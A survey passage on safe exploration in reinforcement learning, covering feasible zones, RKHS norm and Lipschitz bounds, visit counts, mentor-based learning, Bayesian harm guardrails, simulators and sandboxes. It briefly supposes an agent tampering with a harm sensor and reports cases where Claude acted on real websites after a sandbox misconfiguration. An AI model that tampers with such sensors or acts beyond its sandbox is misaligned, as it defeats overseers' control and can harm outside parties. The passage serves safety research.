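All these methods depend on the same feedback loop. A better model lets them certify a larger safe region, and exploring that region provides data for a better model. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* studies where this process ends.

Here the model lists every state that could follow each state and action, without giving probabilities. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that the agent never has to leave. Every state in the zone satisfies the safety constraint, and every possible next state is paired with at least one action in the zone. The largest feasible zone can grow as the model lists fewer possible next states.

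The paper's algorithm, SEE, alternates between two steps. First, it computes the largest feasible zone under the current model. Then the agent tries every state-action pair in this zone, and SEE removes all possibilities that contradict the results. One try per pair is enough because the environment is deterministic.

SEE uses a Lipschitz constant to learn about pairs outside the zone. Suppose states are whole numbers, the constant is 2, and the agent has observed that one pair leads to state 5. An untried pair at a distance of 1 from it must then lead to a state between 3 and 7. If the model had allowed anything from 1 to 8, SEE can remove 1, 2 and 8. The paper proves that the largest zone can't grow without some assumption of this kind, because the agent can collect data only inside the zone.

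The zone never shrinks, and the model's uncertainty never grows. With finitely many states and actions, the process reaches an equilibrium after finitely many rounds. The zone is then the largest the model allows, and the model is the most precise that data from the zone can support. The agent can't safely learn more unless somebody supplies new knowledge or starts it in a separate safe region.

The equilibrium can be very sensitive to the Lipschitz constant. The table shows results for a simple simulated vehicle whose true constant is 1.73.

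| Assumed Lipschitz constant | Rounds until exploration stopped | Share of the true largest zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

All four values are safe because none is below the true constant. But overestimating the constant by about 16% stopped exploration almost immediately, while overestimating it by 10% only slowed exploration. The initial knowledge mattered just as much. When SEE was initially given the exact dynamics for a slightly smaller set of states around the vehicle's resting position, it found only 0.44% of the zone.

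In a three-dimensional steering task, SEE found 95.78% of the largest zone, and on a pendulum it found 52%. The missing half of the pendulum's zone may be impossible to explore safely with the given knowledge. SEE may also have missed it because removing every impossible transition is NP-hard, so SEE removes only those that a simpler test can find. On a real machine, an operator wouldn't know how much of the zone was missing, since calculating that share requires the true dynamics.

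## Checking the constants and counting the visits a guarantee needs

SEE stopped exploring almost at once when its Lipschitz constant was 16% too high. Most proofs about safe sets and learned dynamics assume at least one such constant, and experiments often use a different value from the one in the proof. Before relying on a guarantee, an operator should find out where each constant came from, then calculate how many visits the theorem requires before the guarantee of a good policy applies.

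### What an RKHS norm measures

The constant that causes the most trouble is the RKHS norm bound B. Every kernel comes with its own family of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The simplest members are weighted sums of copies of the kernel, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the norm of such a function is

‖f‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ).

If two neighbouring settings have a correlation of 0.9, a function with the value 0.1 at both has a norm of at least 0.10. If the value instead drops from 0.1 to −0.1 between them, the norm is at least 0.45, because producing the drop requires weights of 1 and −1, whose contributions nearly cancel. The norm therefore grows with the size of a function, and grows much faster if the function changes abruptly.

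The intervals in SafeOpt's safety proof have to extend more than ten standard deviations to either side of the prediction when the function has a norm of 10, but the quadrotor tests used two standard deviations.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known ways of writing the norm and found none that lets an engineer calculate a concrete bound from realistic assumptions, except in trivial cases. One formula adds up the function's frequency components, giving more weight to the high ones. It helps intuition but doesn't show how to calculate a bound from facts about a motor or a valve. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, repeat this conclusion for control engineers. The norm also depends on the kernel, so a bound that is right for one length scale (the distance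 over which values stay related) can be wrong for another.

Guessing high doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can tell whether a guess is high without a rough idea of the constant's size, and a bound that is much too high can stop exploration altogether.

### What a wrong number does

Every implementation of SafeOpt and its relatives that Fiedler and colleagues knew of replaced the proven interval width with a rule of thumb. GoSafe, for example, used three standard deviations. To test such rules, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. On average, a band of two standard deviations failed to contain the whole function in 27% of the data sets, but the rate varied greatly between functions.

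They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with a permitted failure probability of 1%. Each run started from settings known to be safe and lasted 20 measurements. In rows with a norm bound, the interval width came from a valid formula that uses the data actually collected. Performance is the function's value at the recommended setting, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%. The last row is for LoSBO, an algorithm that doesn't need a norm bound.

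| Interval width | Runs with a violation (average) | Runs with a violation (worst function) | Runs that never got started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

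With a norm bound of 2.5, the average violation rate across functions was below the permitted 1%, but on the worst function more than one run in eight broke the safety limit. A test of the average alone would have passed this bound, even though the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately. The rate for each function matters because an operator has one machine with one function.

The correct bound prevented all violations, but almost a third of the runs never started. Doubling the bound raised that share to two thirds. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, and 12.57% of runs had violations.

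### Using a slope instead of a norm

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It certifies a new setting a′ if an earlier measurement y, taken at a setting a, satisfies

y − E − L · distance(a, a′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. This is SafeOpt's certification rule with y − E as the lower bound on the score at a. If L and E are correct, a′ is certain to be safe, where SafeOpt promises safety only with high probability. A Gaussian process still picks which certified setting to try next, but a bad model can now only make the search slower.

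An engineer can at least understand both constants. L bounds how sensitive the machine is to a change of settings. Fiedler and colleagues suggest getting it from physics or a detailed simulation, but this isn't always possible. Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, write that the need for Lipschitz constants limited SafeOpt's practical use. LoSBO did well in the table partly because it received a constant computed from the true function, with 10% added. The test therefore shows how LoSBO performs with a correct constant, which an operator would still have to find.

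The noise bound E can also fail, because Gaussian noise has no largest error. If the operator sets E to three standard deviations, about one reading in 740 overstates the true score by more than E. Fiedler and colleagues used bounded noise and set E to twice its limit to keep the agent away from settings that are only just safe. Such a setting can give a reading below the threshold, which on a real machine might trigger an expensive and unnecessary emergency stop.

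LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search finds the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they saw no such cases in their tests.

### Estimating the norm while exploring

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but estimates it from data. A neural network predicts the norm from the measurements so far. The algorithm generates thousands of random functions that agree with those measurements up to noise, and calculates their norms. It accepts the prediction only if it is at least the average of these norms plus a statistical margin. If the prediction keeps failing this test, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor. In an example with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable estimate was 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

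The guarantee assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. Whether this holds depends on a limit the designer sets for the functions' random weights, so the designer has to guess this limit instead of the norm. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large and there are few measurements. In one test, they deliberately set the limit too low. The network's prediction still kept the agent safe, but the probability in the theorem no longer meant much.

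*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a value near the top of the list. With the paper's settings, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm, discards somewhat fewer than 80 of the largest and uses the next largest norm as its bound, unless the network predicts a higher one. The paper also proves that the resulting search is safe, which the 2024 paper did not. The proven probability of a run without violations is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this figure itself holds only with 99% confidence.

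In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm twice, well within the permitted 10%. But these functions were weighted sums with random centres and weights, much like the ones the algorithm generates. The test therefore nearly guarantees the proof's assumption that the norms of the true function and the random functions come from the same probability distribution. Nothing guarantees this for real-world functions, and the paper acknowledges that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the unknown function.

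On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when the bound on the norm was set to 1, and failed to find the maximum in the time allowed when it was set to 25. The new method found the maximum without a violation. It also stayed safe in six simulated control tasks and on a real pendulum. In the simulated tasks, SafeOpt with a low bound often broke the limits (the lunar lander crashed, for instance), and with a high bound it mostly explored very little or stopped early.

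Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) present a newer method that doesn't need a norm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. It draws random functions from a model the designer specifies, adjusts them to fit the data, and uses the highest and lowest values at each setting as the interval. The functions may have jumps, which a Lipschitz constant rules out. In an example with 1,000 settings, the standard theorem requires 21,338 random functions for an interval that contains the truth with 90% probability. A refined version drew 1,877 in all and ended with 674.

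This method tuned a real pendulum in 20 experiments without a violation. However, the theorem covers each experiment separately. If each is allowed a 10% chance of failure, the theorem guarantees nothing about a run of ten or more. It also assumes that the true function comes from the designer's model, and the effect of a wrong model is an open question.

### Why data can't settle the matter

Measurements can show that a constant is too small. If two readings differ by more than L times the distance between the points where they were taken, plus 2E, then L or E is too small. To check the norm bound B, one can compute the smallest norm of any function that passes through a set of noise-free measurements. If that norm is above B, then B is too small.

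Passing such a test proves little, because finite data can in general only underestimate the norm, as Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. In the example with two neighbouring settings, a measurement of 0.1 at the first shows only that the norm is at least 0.10. A measurement of −0.1 at the second raises this lower bound to 0.45. If the safety threshold is 0, the second setting is unsafe, so a safe agent never takes the measurement that would raise its estimate.

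Estimating a Lipschitz constant from data makes the argument for safety circular. The estimate is reliable only if the data cover the places where the function changes fastest, but the agent needs the constant to know which of those places it may visit. Fiedler and colleagues reject the usual estimation methods because the measurements would already have to be safe.

The fastest changes may well be in the unsafe region. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues give the example of a system whose deviation from its target is multiplied by a number a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 but grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. An agent that has tried only values of a well below 1 has seen no jump like this.

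PACSBO and its 2025 successor reduce the problem by estimating separate norms for small regions around the data, so that the function's erratic behaviour far away doesn't affect those estimates. But the safe set can grow only if some of these regions extend beyond the data, into areas where the function may start to change quickly.

Wenzel and colleagues can estimate the norm itself if the circularity doesn't arise. They measure the function on finer and finer grids, calculate the smallest possible norm each time, and fit a curve to estimate where the rising values will level off. For a sine wave with a true norm of 21.192, one version gave 21.190, and another, designed to give an upper bound, gave 21.288. The method needs noise-free measurements everywhere, including at unsafe settings, and used up to 6,561 grid points in two dimensions. This is fine for a function a computer can evaluate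 offline, such as the chemical-reactor controller they tested, but on a machine that can break, somebody would have to try the unsafe settings first.

### Counting the visits

Suppose all the constants are correct. The operator can then calculate how much data a theorem requires. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* provides everything needed to do this for CoLSafe-MDP, the safe-set method that averages nearby measurements. The test grid has S = 400 states, a Lipschitz constant of L = 0.08, a bandwidth of λ = 1 (how far away a measurement may be and still count), a noise level of σ = 0.04 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05. After N measurements within the bandwidth of a state, the error margin there is at most

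Lλ + σ · (√(1 + N) / N) · √( 2 ln( (2S/δ) · √(1 + N) ) ).

The first term stays at 0.08, so the second has to fall to 0.02 to bring the total down to 0.10. The second term is 0.0201 with 96 measurements and just under 0.02 with 97.

In the worst case, the agent needs 97 visits of its own to every state, or 38,800 in all. It may also have to cross the whole safe set before each visit. The longest trip on an open 20 by 20 grid is 38 moves, so exploration could take about 1.47 million moves. If the safe set winds around obstacles, that trip may be longer.

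The policy may still fall short of the best safe one by up to 2 × 0.10 / (1 − 0.99) = 20, out of a possible 100 if rewards are at most 1 per step. Reducing the error margin to 0.09 takes 407 measurements per state and lowers the maximum shortfall only to 18.

According to the paper, exploration is faster in practice because each measurement also reduces the uncertainty at neighbouring states. On this grid, a measurement counts for the state itself and up to four neighbours. If all 400 states were certified and every measurement counted for five of them, the total would be about 7,760 measurements instead of 38,800.

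The designer could also make the bandwidth much smaller than the grid spacing, so that each state's estimate uses only its own measurements. The worst case would still be 97 visits per state, and the permitted loss would drop to just over 4. But the agent would learn nothing about neighbouring states from a measurement, so it would probably need more visits in practice.

### How the count grows

The table repeats the calculation for grids with more dimensions, with 20 positions along each and all other constants unchanged.

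| Dimensions | States | Measurements per state | Total measurements | Longest trip (moves) | Worst-case moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 97 | 38,800 | 38 | 1.47 million |
| 3 | 8,000 | 122 | 976,000 | 57 | 55.6 million |
| 4 | 160,000 | 147 | 23.5 million | 76 | 1.79 billion |

The number of visits needed per state rises slowly with the number of states, which appears only inside a logarithm, as in the Hoeffding count for a learned shield. Nearly all of the growth in total visits comes from having more states to visit.

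Methods that work without a grid have the same problem. LoSBO's rule certifies a ball around each measurement as safe. A ball with a radius of 0.1 covers about 3% of a square with sides of length 1, but only about 0.0005% of a six-dimensional cube with sides of the same length. A grid-free variant of LoSBO searches inside these balls directly, and Zagorowska and colleagues cut SafeOpt's computing time to a seventh by replacing its grid search with a series of optimization problems. Both changes make the computation faster, but a measurement still gives information only about points as near to it as before.

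For Gaussian processes, the count depends on the information gain γ, which widens the intervals. In a tighter version of the formula from Berkenkamp and colleagues' proof, the number of standard deviations to either side is

B + R √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ),

where R is the noise level. With B = 2, R = 1 and δ = 1%, this is 7.6 for γ = 10 and 16.5 for γ = 100. To keep the interval equally narrow, the standard deviation has to fall by more than half, which takes nearly five times as many measurements at the same setting. In more dimensions, each measurement reveals less about the rest of the space, so there is more left to learn and γ keeps growing for longer. If γ grew as fast as the number of measurements, the intervals might never become narrow. Fiedler and colleagues note that SafeOpt's exploration guarantee is empty unless γ grows slowly enough.

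### Unsafe, or safe but poor

A constant that is too small can make the agent unsafe, and more data won't fix it. Suppose the designer of the grid task sets L to 0.04 when it is really 0.08. A state's estimate may be 0.08 too high because it averages in safer neighbours, but the algorithm allows for an error of only 0.04. It then subtracts 0.04 instead of 0.08 when it certifies the next state one unit away, so that state's true score can be as much as 0.08 below the threshold. Early on, the margin for noise may be wide enough to keep the agent out, but it shrinks as measurements accumulate, and the agent becomes more likely to enter.

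By contrast, CoLSafe-MDP stays safe even with too few visits, because its safety proof doesn't depend on how much the agent explores. If an operator stops exploration after 5,000 moves instead of 1.47 million, the safe set is smaller and the policy perhaps poor, but the agent is no more likely to enter an unsafe state. A Lipschitz constant that is too large also hurts only performance, but more visits may never make up that loss.

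This separation holds only if the method treats anything unknown as unsafe and its constants don't come from the agent's own data. A learned shield that allows untried actions becomes safe only after the agent has tried the dangerous ones, so an agent with too few visits will still have accidents. PACSBO and its successor calculate the norm bound from the agent's measurements, so too few visits can also make that bound wrong.

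## Finding out what is dangerous without trying it

If the first visit to a state destroys the agent, it can't learn from more visits. When the only direct test of a dangerous action is to take it, as in the Heaven or Hell example, the agent has to learn about the danger another way. It can ask somebody who already knows or predict harm from related experience. The operator can also let it practise where mistakes do no damage, or give it records of what others have done.

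### Letting an advisor take the step

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that, in each round, either acts or delegates the decision to an advisor. If it delegates, the advisor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the new state. The environment is never reset and may contain traps.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes an MDP with finitely many states and actions, together with the advisor's behaviour in it. Kosoy assumes that the advisor is "sane" under every hypothesis, meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the reward still available in the long run, and that in every state it takes a best long-run action with probability greater than some ε. The assumption sets no other limit on how poorly the advisor may act.

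Suppose the agent reaches a bridge and considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, the bridge is sound and crossing it is the best action, so a sane advisor with ε = 10% crosses more than one time in ten. Under the second, the bridge would collapse, so a sane advisor never crosses. The agent can test these hypotheses without crossing the bridge itself by delegating to the advisor. A single crossing rules out the second hypothesis. If the advisor stays off the bridge 30 times in a row, the probability that the bridge is sound drops from 50% to about 4% or less.

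The agent acts for itself only when, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor has some chance of taking the same action. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, because otherwise an improbable hypothesis could keep it delegating to the advisor forever. This leaves a small risk that the agent drops the true hypothesis and then enters a trap.

With a discount factor of γ, the agent in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the typical number of delegations no faster than its 1/4 power. Regret here compares the agent with the best possible policy, so the agent can end up performing much better than its advisor.

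The constants in the bound are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 10%, and non-fatal mistakes that each lose about nine steps' worth of reward, the regret bound falls below the total available reward only for horizons above roughly 320 million steps, assuming the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The agent's parameters also depend on the horizon, so the designer has to choose the horizon beforehand.

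### When no answer carries over

A finite list of hypotheses is a strong assumption for an agent in the physical world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops it. In the paper's model, the agent receives an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities over all steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities, because in reality we see only whether a catastrophe happened.

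To use an answer more than once, the agent has to apply it to similar inputs. The paper assumes local generalization, which means that copying the mentor's action from another input x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe at x by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. If L is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, the copied action adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

This isn't enough by itself. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action's risk is zero at the section's edges and rises to 0.005% in the middle, which local generalization permits with L = 1. The safe action varies from section to section without a pattern, so the learner can't use an answer from one section to work out the safe action in the next.

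An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps leaves at least 9,000 sections without an answer. In those sections it has to guess, and it picks the risky action on roughly 450,000 steps, with an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor always avoids it.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer, even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance. In the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a constant rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

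### A mentor whose policy can be learned

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The second main theorem assumes that the policy belongs to a known class with a limited VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because a single obstacle can get either answer, but none of the rules brakes for the farther of two obstacles and not for the nearer one.

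The theorem also requires some randomness in the inputs, so that they can't all fall in a tiny region chosen to cause mistakes. If an adversary can choose every input exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension instead, a stricter condition that even the braking rule fails when distances can take any value.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step, it draws a policy according to these weights. Before following the policy's suggestion, it looks for a similar earlier input for which the mentor chose the same action. If there is none, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate. The weights limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the check for similar inputs limits the harm when it does.

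With n input dimensions and T steps, regret is at most about T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For one dimension and a million steps, that means an added risk of 1% and 100,000 questions, before constants and logarithmic factors. The total risk for the whole run goes to zero as the planned run gets longer, because the agent requires more similarity before it reuses an old answer. It therefore asks more questions in total, but on a smaller share of steps.

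### One attempt and infinitely many states

The 2024 model rewards only avoiding catastrophe, so its result doesn't cover how well an agent otherwise performs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, extends the result to MDPs with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. The infinite case matters because a real agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so it may be unable to ask for help in every state, as it eventually could if there were finitely many.

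The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The numbers below are for a one-dimensional state, a million steps and L = 1, and leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

1. An ordinary learning algorithm sees the right answer after every step. The first reduction shows it only a random sample of about 31,600 answers. The limit on its mistakes rises in proportion, from about 1 to about 32.
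2. The second reduction adds the check for similar states. The agent trusts an old answer only within a distance of 0.001, so each of the 32 mistakes adds at most 0.001 to the risk. The total is about 0.032.
3. The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and proves that it also earns a high reward. Regret in the MDP is at most about T times the previous total, or roughly 32,000 out of a possible million.

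The third step works because the agent never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, so it behaves the same way whatever they are. The bound on risk therefore holds for every set of probabilities that satisfies local generalization, and Plaut and colleagues can choose a set that represents the MDP's transitions. This lets them bound how much worse the agent's states become than the mentor's. When mistakes are permanent, ending up in worse states is the main danger.

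Both regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows what this means as n increases.

| State dimensions | Bound for a million steps | Steps until the bound is a tenth of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 316,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10²² |

Ignoring constants, the theorem allows an agent in ten dimensions to ask the mentor on more than half of the steps in a million-step run, and also to lose more than half of the reward. The bounds are this weak because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers and needs many of them to cover the space. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, already has 11 dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded answers could improve the bounds considerably.

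They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The number of questions is one obstacle. Another is that it needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. Local generalization can also fail if the description of a state leaves out what matters. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a description that records only size will put them too close together.

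Unlike most safe-set methods, the algorithm doesn't require a value for L. But regret grows in proportion to L, so an operator who doesn't know L can't calculate how safe the agent is.

### What the mentor has to get right

Kosoy's advisor can be mediocre as long as it never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes any kind of mistake, but their agent only learns to do about as well as the mentor. If the mentor has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe during the run, an agent with almost no regret has about the same chance. The 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests avoiding the application if no such mentor exists.

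The mentor in both Plaut papers also follows one fixed policy and answers before the agent acts. A doctor who judges the same scan differently on Monday and Friday doesn't fit this model. Neither does a backup driver who needs two seconds to look up when the car needs an answer within half a second. The proofs limit how many questions the agent asks, but not how close together it asks them.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, require less judgment from the mentor, who has to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. Their agent can have several mentors, and it works in the same very general environments as the asymptotically optimal agents of Cohen and colleagues. Unlike those agents, it doesn't need to try everything, because it leaves exploration to the mentors.

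True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a reward of −L possible, a large loss that never occurs. Suppose L is 100 and familiar behaviour earns 0.9 per step. If the agent gives a new plan a 99.8% chance of earning 1 per step and a 0.2% chance of earning −100 per step, the plan's expected value is about 0.80, so the agent declines it. After long experience of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new. If even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

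Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. The paper proves that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time, and that the share of time mentors are in control approaches zero. That share can fall very slowly. With γ = 0.99, the theorem's schedule puts mentors in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about 26% around step one billion, even if the agent never loses confidence.

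The safety theorem covers events that a short computer program can recognise. The agent will not cause such an event unless a mentor has already caused it. The theorem therefore protects against simple disasters that every mentor avoids, but not against complicated disasters or ones that a mentor has already caused. The agent is also a mathematical construction that no computer can run exactly.

### Predicting harm from several theories

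An agent without a mentor can abstain, but Liaw and Plaut showed that abstaining teaches it nothing when every input is unfamiliar. The agent may still learn about a serious danger from other experience. Plaut and colleagues give the example of food poisoning, which can make a person more careful about food without killing them, but their model doesn't cover this kind of learning.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use such indirect evidence to bound the probability that an action will cause harm before the agent takes it. Their system holds many theories of how the world works and updates the probability of each as data arrive. Every theory predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. They assume that one theory is right but nobody knows which. Most of the other theories might disagree with it, so the safe course is to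 act on the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory that is still plausible.

The first result assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. The system multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm that theory predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. After enough data, the chosen theory predicts a probability of harm at least as high as the true one, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

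The second result covers a learning agent's data, which aren't independent because the agent's policy keeps changing. The system ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest prediction among the theories kept.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Share of the running total | Predicted chance of harm |
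|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 29% | 0.5% |
| C | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| D | 4% | 4% | 30% |
| E | 1% | 1% | 90% |

With α = 5%, the system keeps A, B and C, and the bound is 2%. With α = 2%, it also keeps D, and the bound rises to 30%. With α = 0.5%, it keeps all five, and the bound is 90%. The probability-weighted average prediction is about 2.5%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at every step of the run with probability at least 1 − δ, provided α is smaller than δ times the initial probability of the true theory. The true theory therefore has to be among the theories from the start. Nobody knows its initial probability for a real environment, so nobody can be sure that α is small enough.

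### How the bound becomes too cautious

The paper tests the idea on a gambling machine with ten actions. Each action has up to ten features, and its average reward is the number of its features that also appear on a hidden list. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. Every reward gives the agent information about the hidden list, which can help it predict whether an action is dangerous without trying it.

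There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first. For δ = 5%, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Every theory passes this test at the start, so the system uses the one that predicts the most danger. In the experiments, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With values in between, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that used the average prediction, which has no such guarantee. Like many shields, both guardrails limit the risk of each decision, not of a whole episode.

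More data doesn't always make the guardrail less cautious. Suppose two theories agree about everything except one lever, which is harmless under the first and fatal under the second. As long as the second theory passes the test, the guardrail blocks the lever, so the agent never gets data that would change the relative probability of the two. Brorholt and colleagues' robust shield got stuck in the same way. The first theorem excludes such pairs by requiring any two theories to predict different data. The second allows them, but the bound may then stay high forever. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, but that would raise all the earlier questions about the mentor again.

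The data also have to record harm correctly. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor reports it. The two make identical predictions while the sensor works, so data from that period can't distinguish them. If α is small enough, the system keeps both theories. The guardrail can then block the agent's first attempt to tamper with the sensor, provided that tampering is harm under the first theory.

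Computing all this for a realistic world is an unsolved problem. Bengio and colleagues expect to need neural networks to estimate the probabilities, and they ask how to stop an agent from finding actions whose danger the networks underestimate.

### Practising in a simulator

An agent can crash in a simulator as often as the designer likes, so it can meet the requirement to try every action in every state. The results are informative about safety only if the simulator includes every kind of accident the real machine can have. An agent trained in a simulator without ice won't learn about ice, however long it practises. Kosoy gives spacecraft and surgery as cases where a simulation may miss some details of the physical world.

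The simulator's accident rates also have to be right. Suppose the bound of 0.05% per step on the slippery walkway comes from a simulator, and the real rate could be up to one percentage point higher. The bound for the real floor is then 1.05% per step, or about a 65% chance of an accident over 100 steps. Another million simulated steps would hardly change this, because they reduce only the sampling error. They don't reduce the difference between the simulator and the world, which is a model error, like a transition missing from a shield's model.

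Comparing the simulator with the real machine is easy in safe states but dangerous in the others, where the comparison matters most. An agent that maximises its simulated reward may also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, for example by taking a shortcut over ground that would give way in reality.

An operator can rely less on the simulator by using it only to train a cautious first policy, then learning the rest on the real machine, as Wendl and colleagues did with their race car. The simulator then needs to be accurate only about whether that first policy is safe.

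### Learning from records

Records of earlier operation come from the real world, so they contain no simulation error if the machine and its surroundings haven't changed. But they cover only what somebody did. If the earlier operator took the step on the walkway on only 1% of visits, collecting the 400 tries needed to certify that step takes about 40,000 recorded visits. If the operator never took it, more records of that operator can't certify it. The theories of Bengio and colleagues have the same limit, since observed transitions determine probabilities only for pairs of states and actions that can occur in the data.

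Coverage therefore has to match the policy the agent will follow, not the one that produced the records. Careful operators avoid dangerous actions, so their records rarely show what those actions do. The records do show which actions a competent person considered acceptable, and an agent can use this as it would use a mentor's answers. Kosoy reasons that an action a sane advisor has taken in a state is safe in that state. The inference fails if the operator was lucky or saw something that the records leave out. For example, if drivers slowed down for ice that no sensor measured, the data will make icy roads look safer than they are at full speed.

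### Keeping a sandbox closed

A sandbox is a working system cut off from everything it could damage, such as a copy of a company's software on an isolated network. The agent's actions have real effects inside the sandbox, and the operator can restore the original state afterwards. A sandbox needs the same coverage as a simulator, as well as a boundary that no action can cross, because a reset can't undo damage outside it.

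That boundary can fail because of a simple setup error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests of the company's language model, Claude, in which a misconfiguration connected a supposedly offline environment to the internet. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less severe cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

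A test that involves a website but has no live access needs a copy or an imitation of the site. Forms submitted there reach nobody, so the test cannot cause harm outside its own environment. But if the imitation reacts differently from the real site, the test is subject to model error, just as a simulator is.

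## Measuring safety while an agent learns

An agent that has practised in a simulator or learned from a mentor must still run on the real task, and evaluators must judge from the records whether it ran safely. Published results often make this difficult because they report only the final policy's cost, which can be low even if the agent had hundreds of accidents while learning.

### What to record

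A useful record has five parts:

- violations during training, with the time of each
- violations by the final policy, tested separately with learning switched off
- the share of steps on which a shield or backup controller overrode the agent
- the share of the certified region the agent visited, and how that region grew
- the reward the agent gave up, compared with an agent that ignores safety or with the best known safe policy

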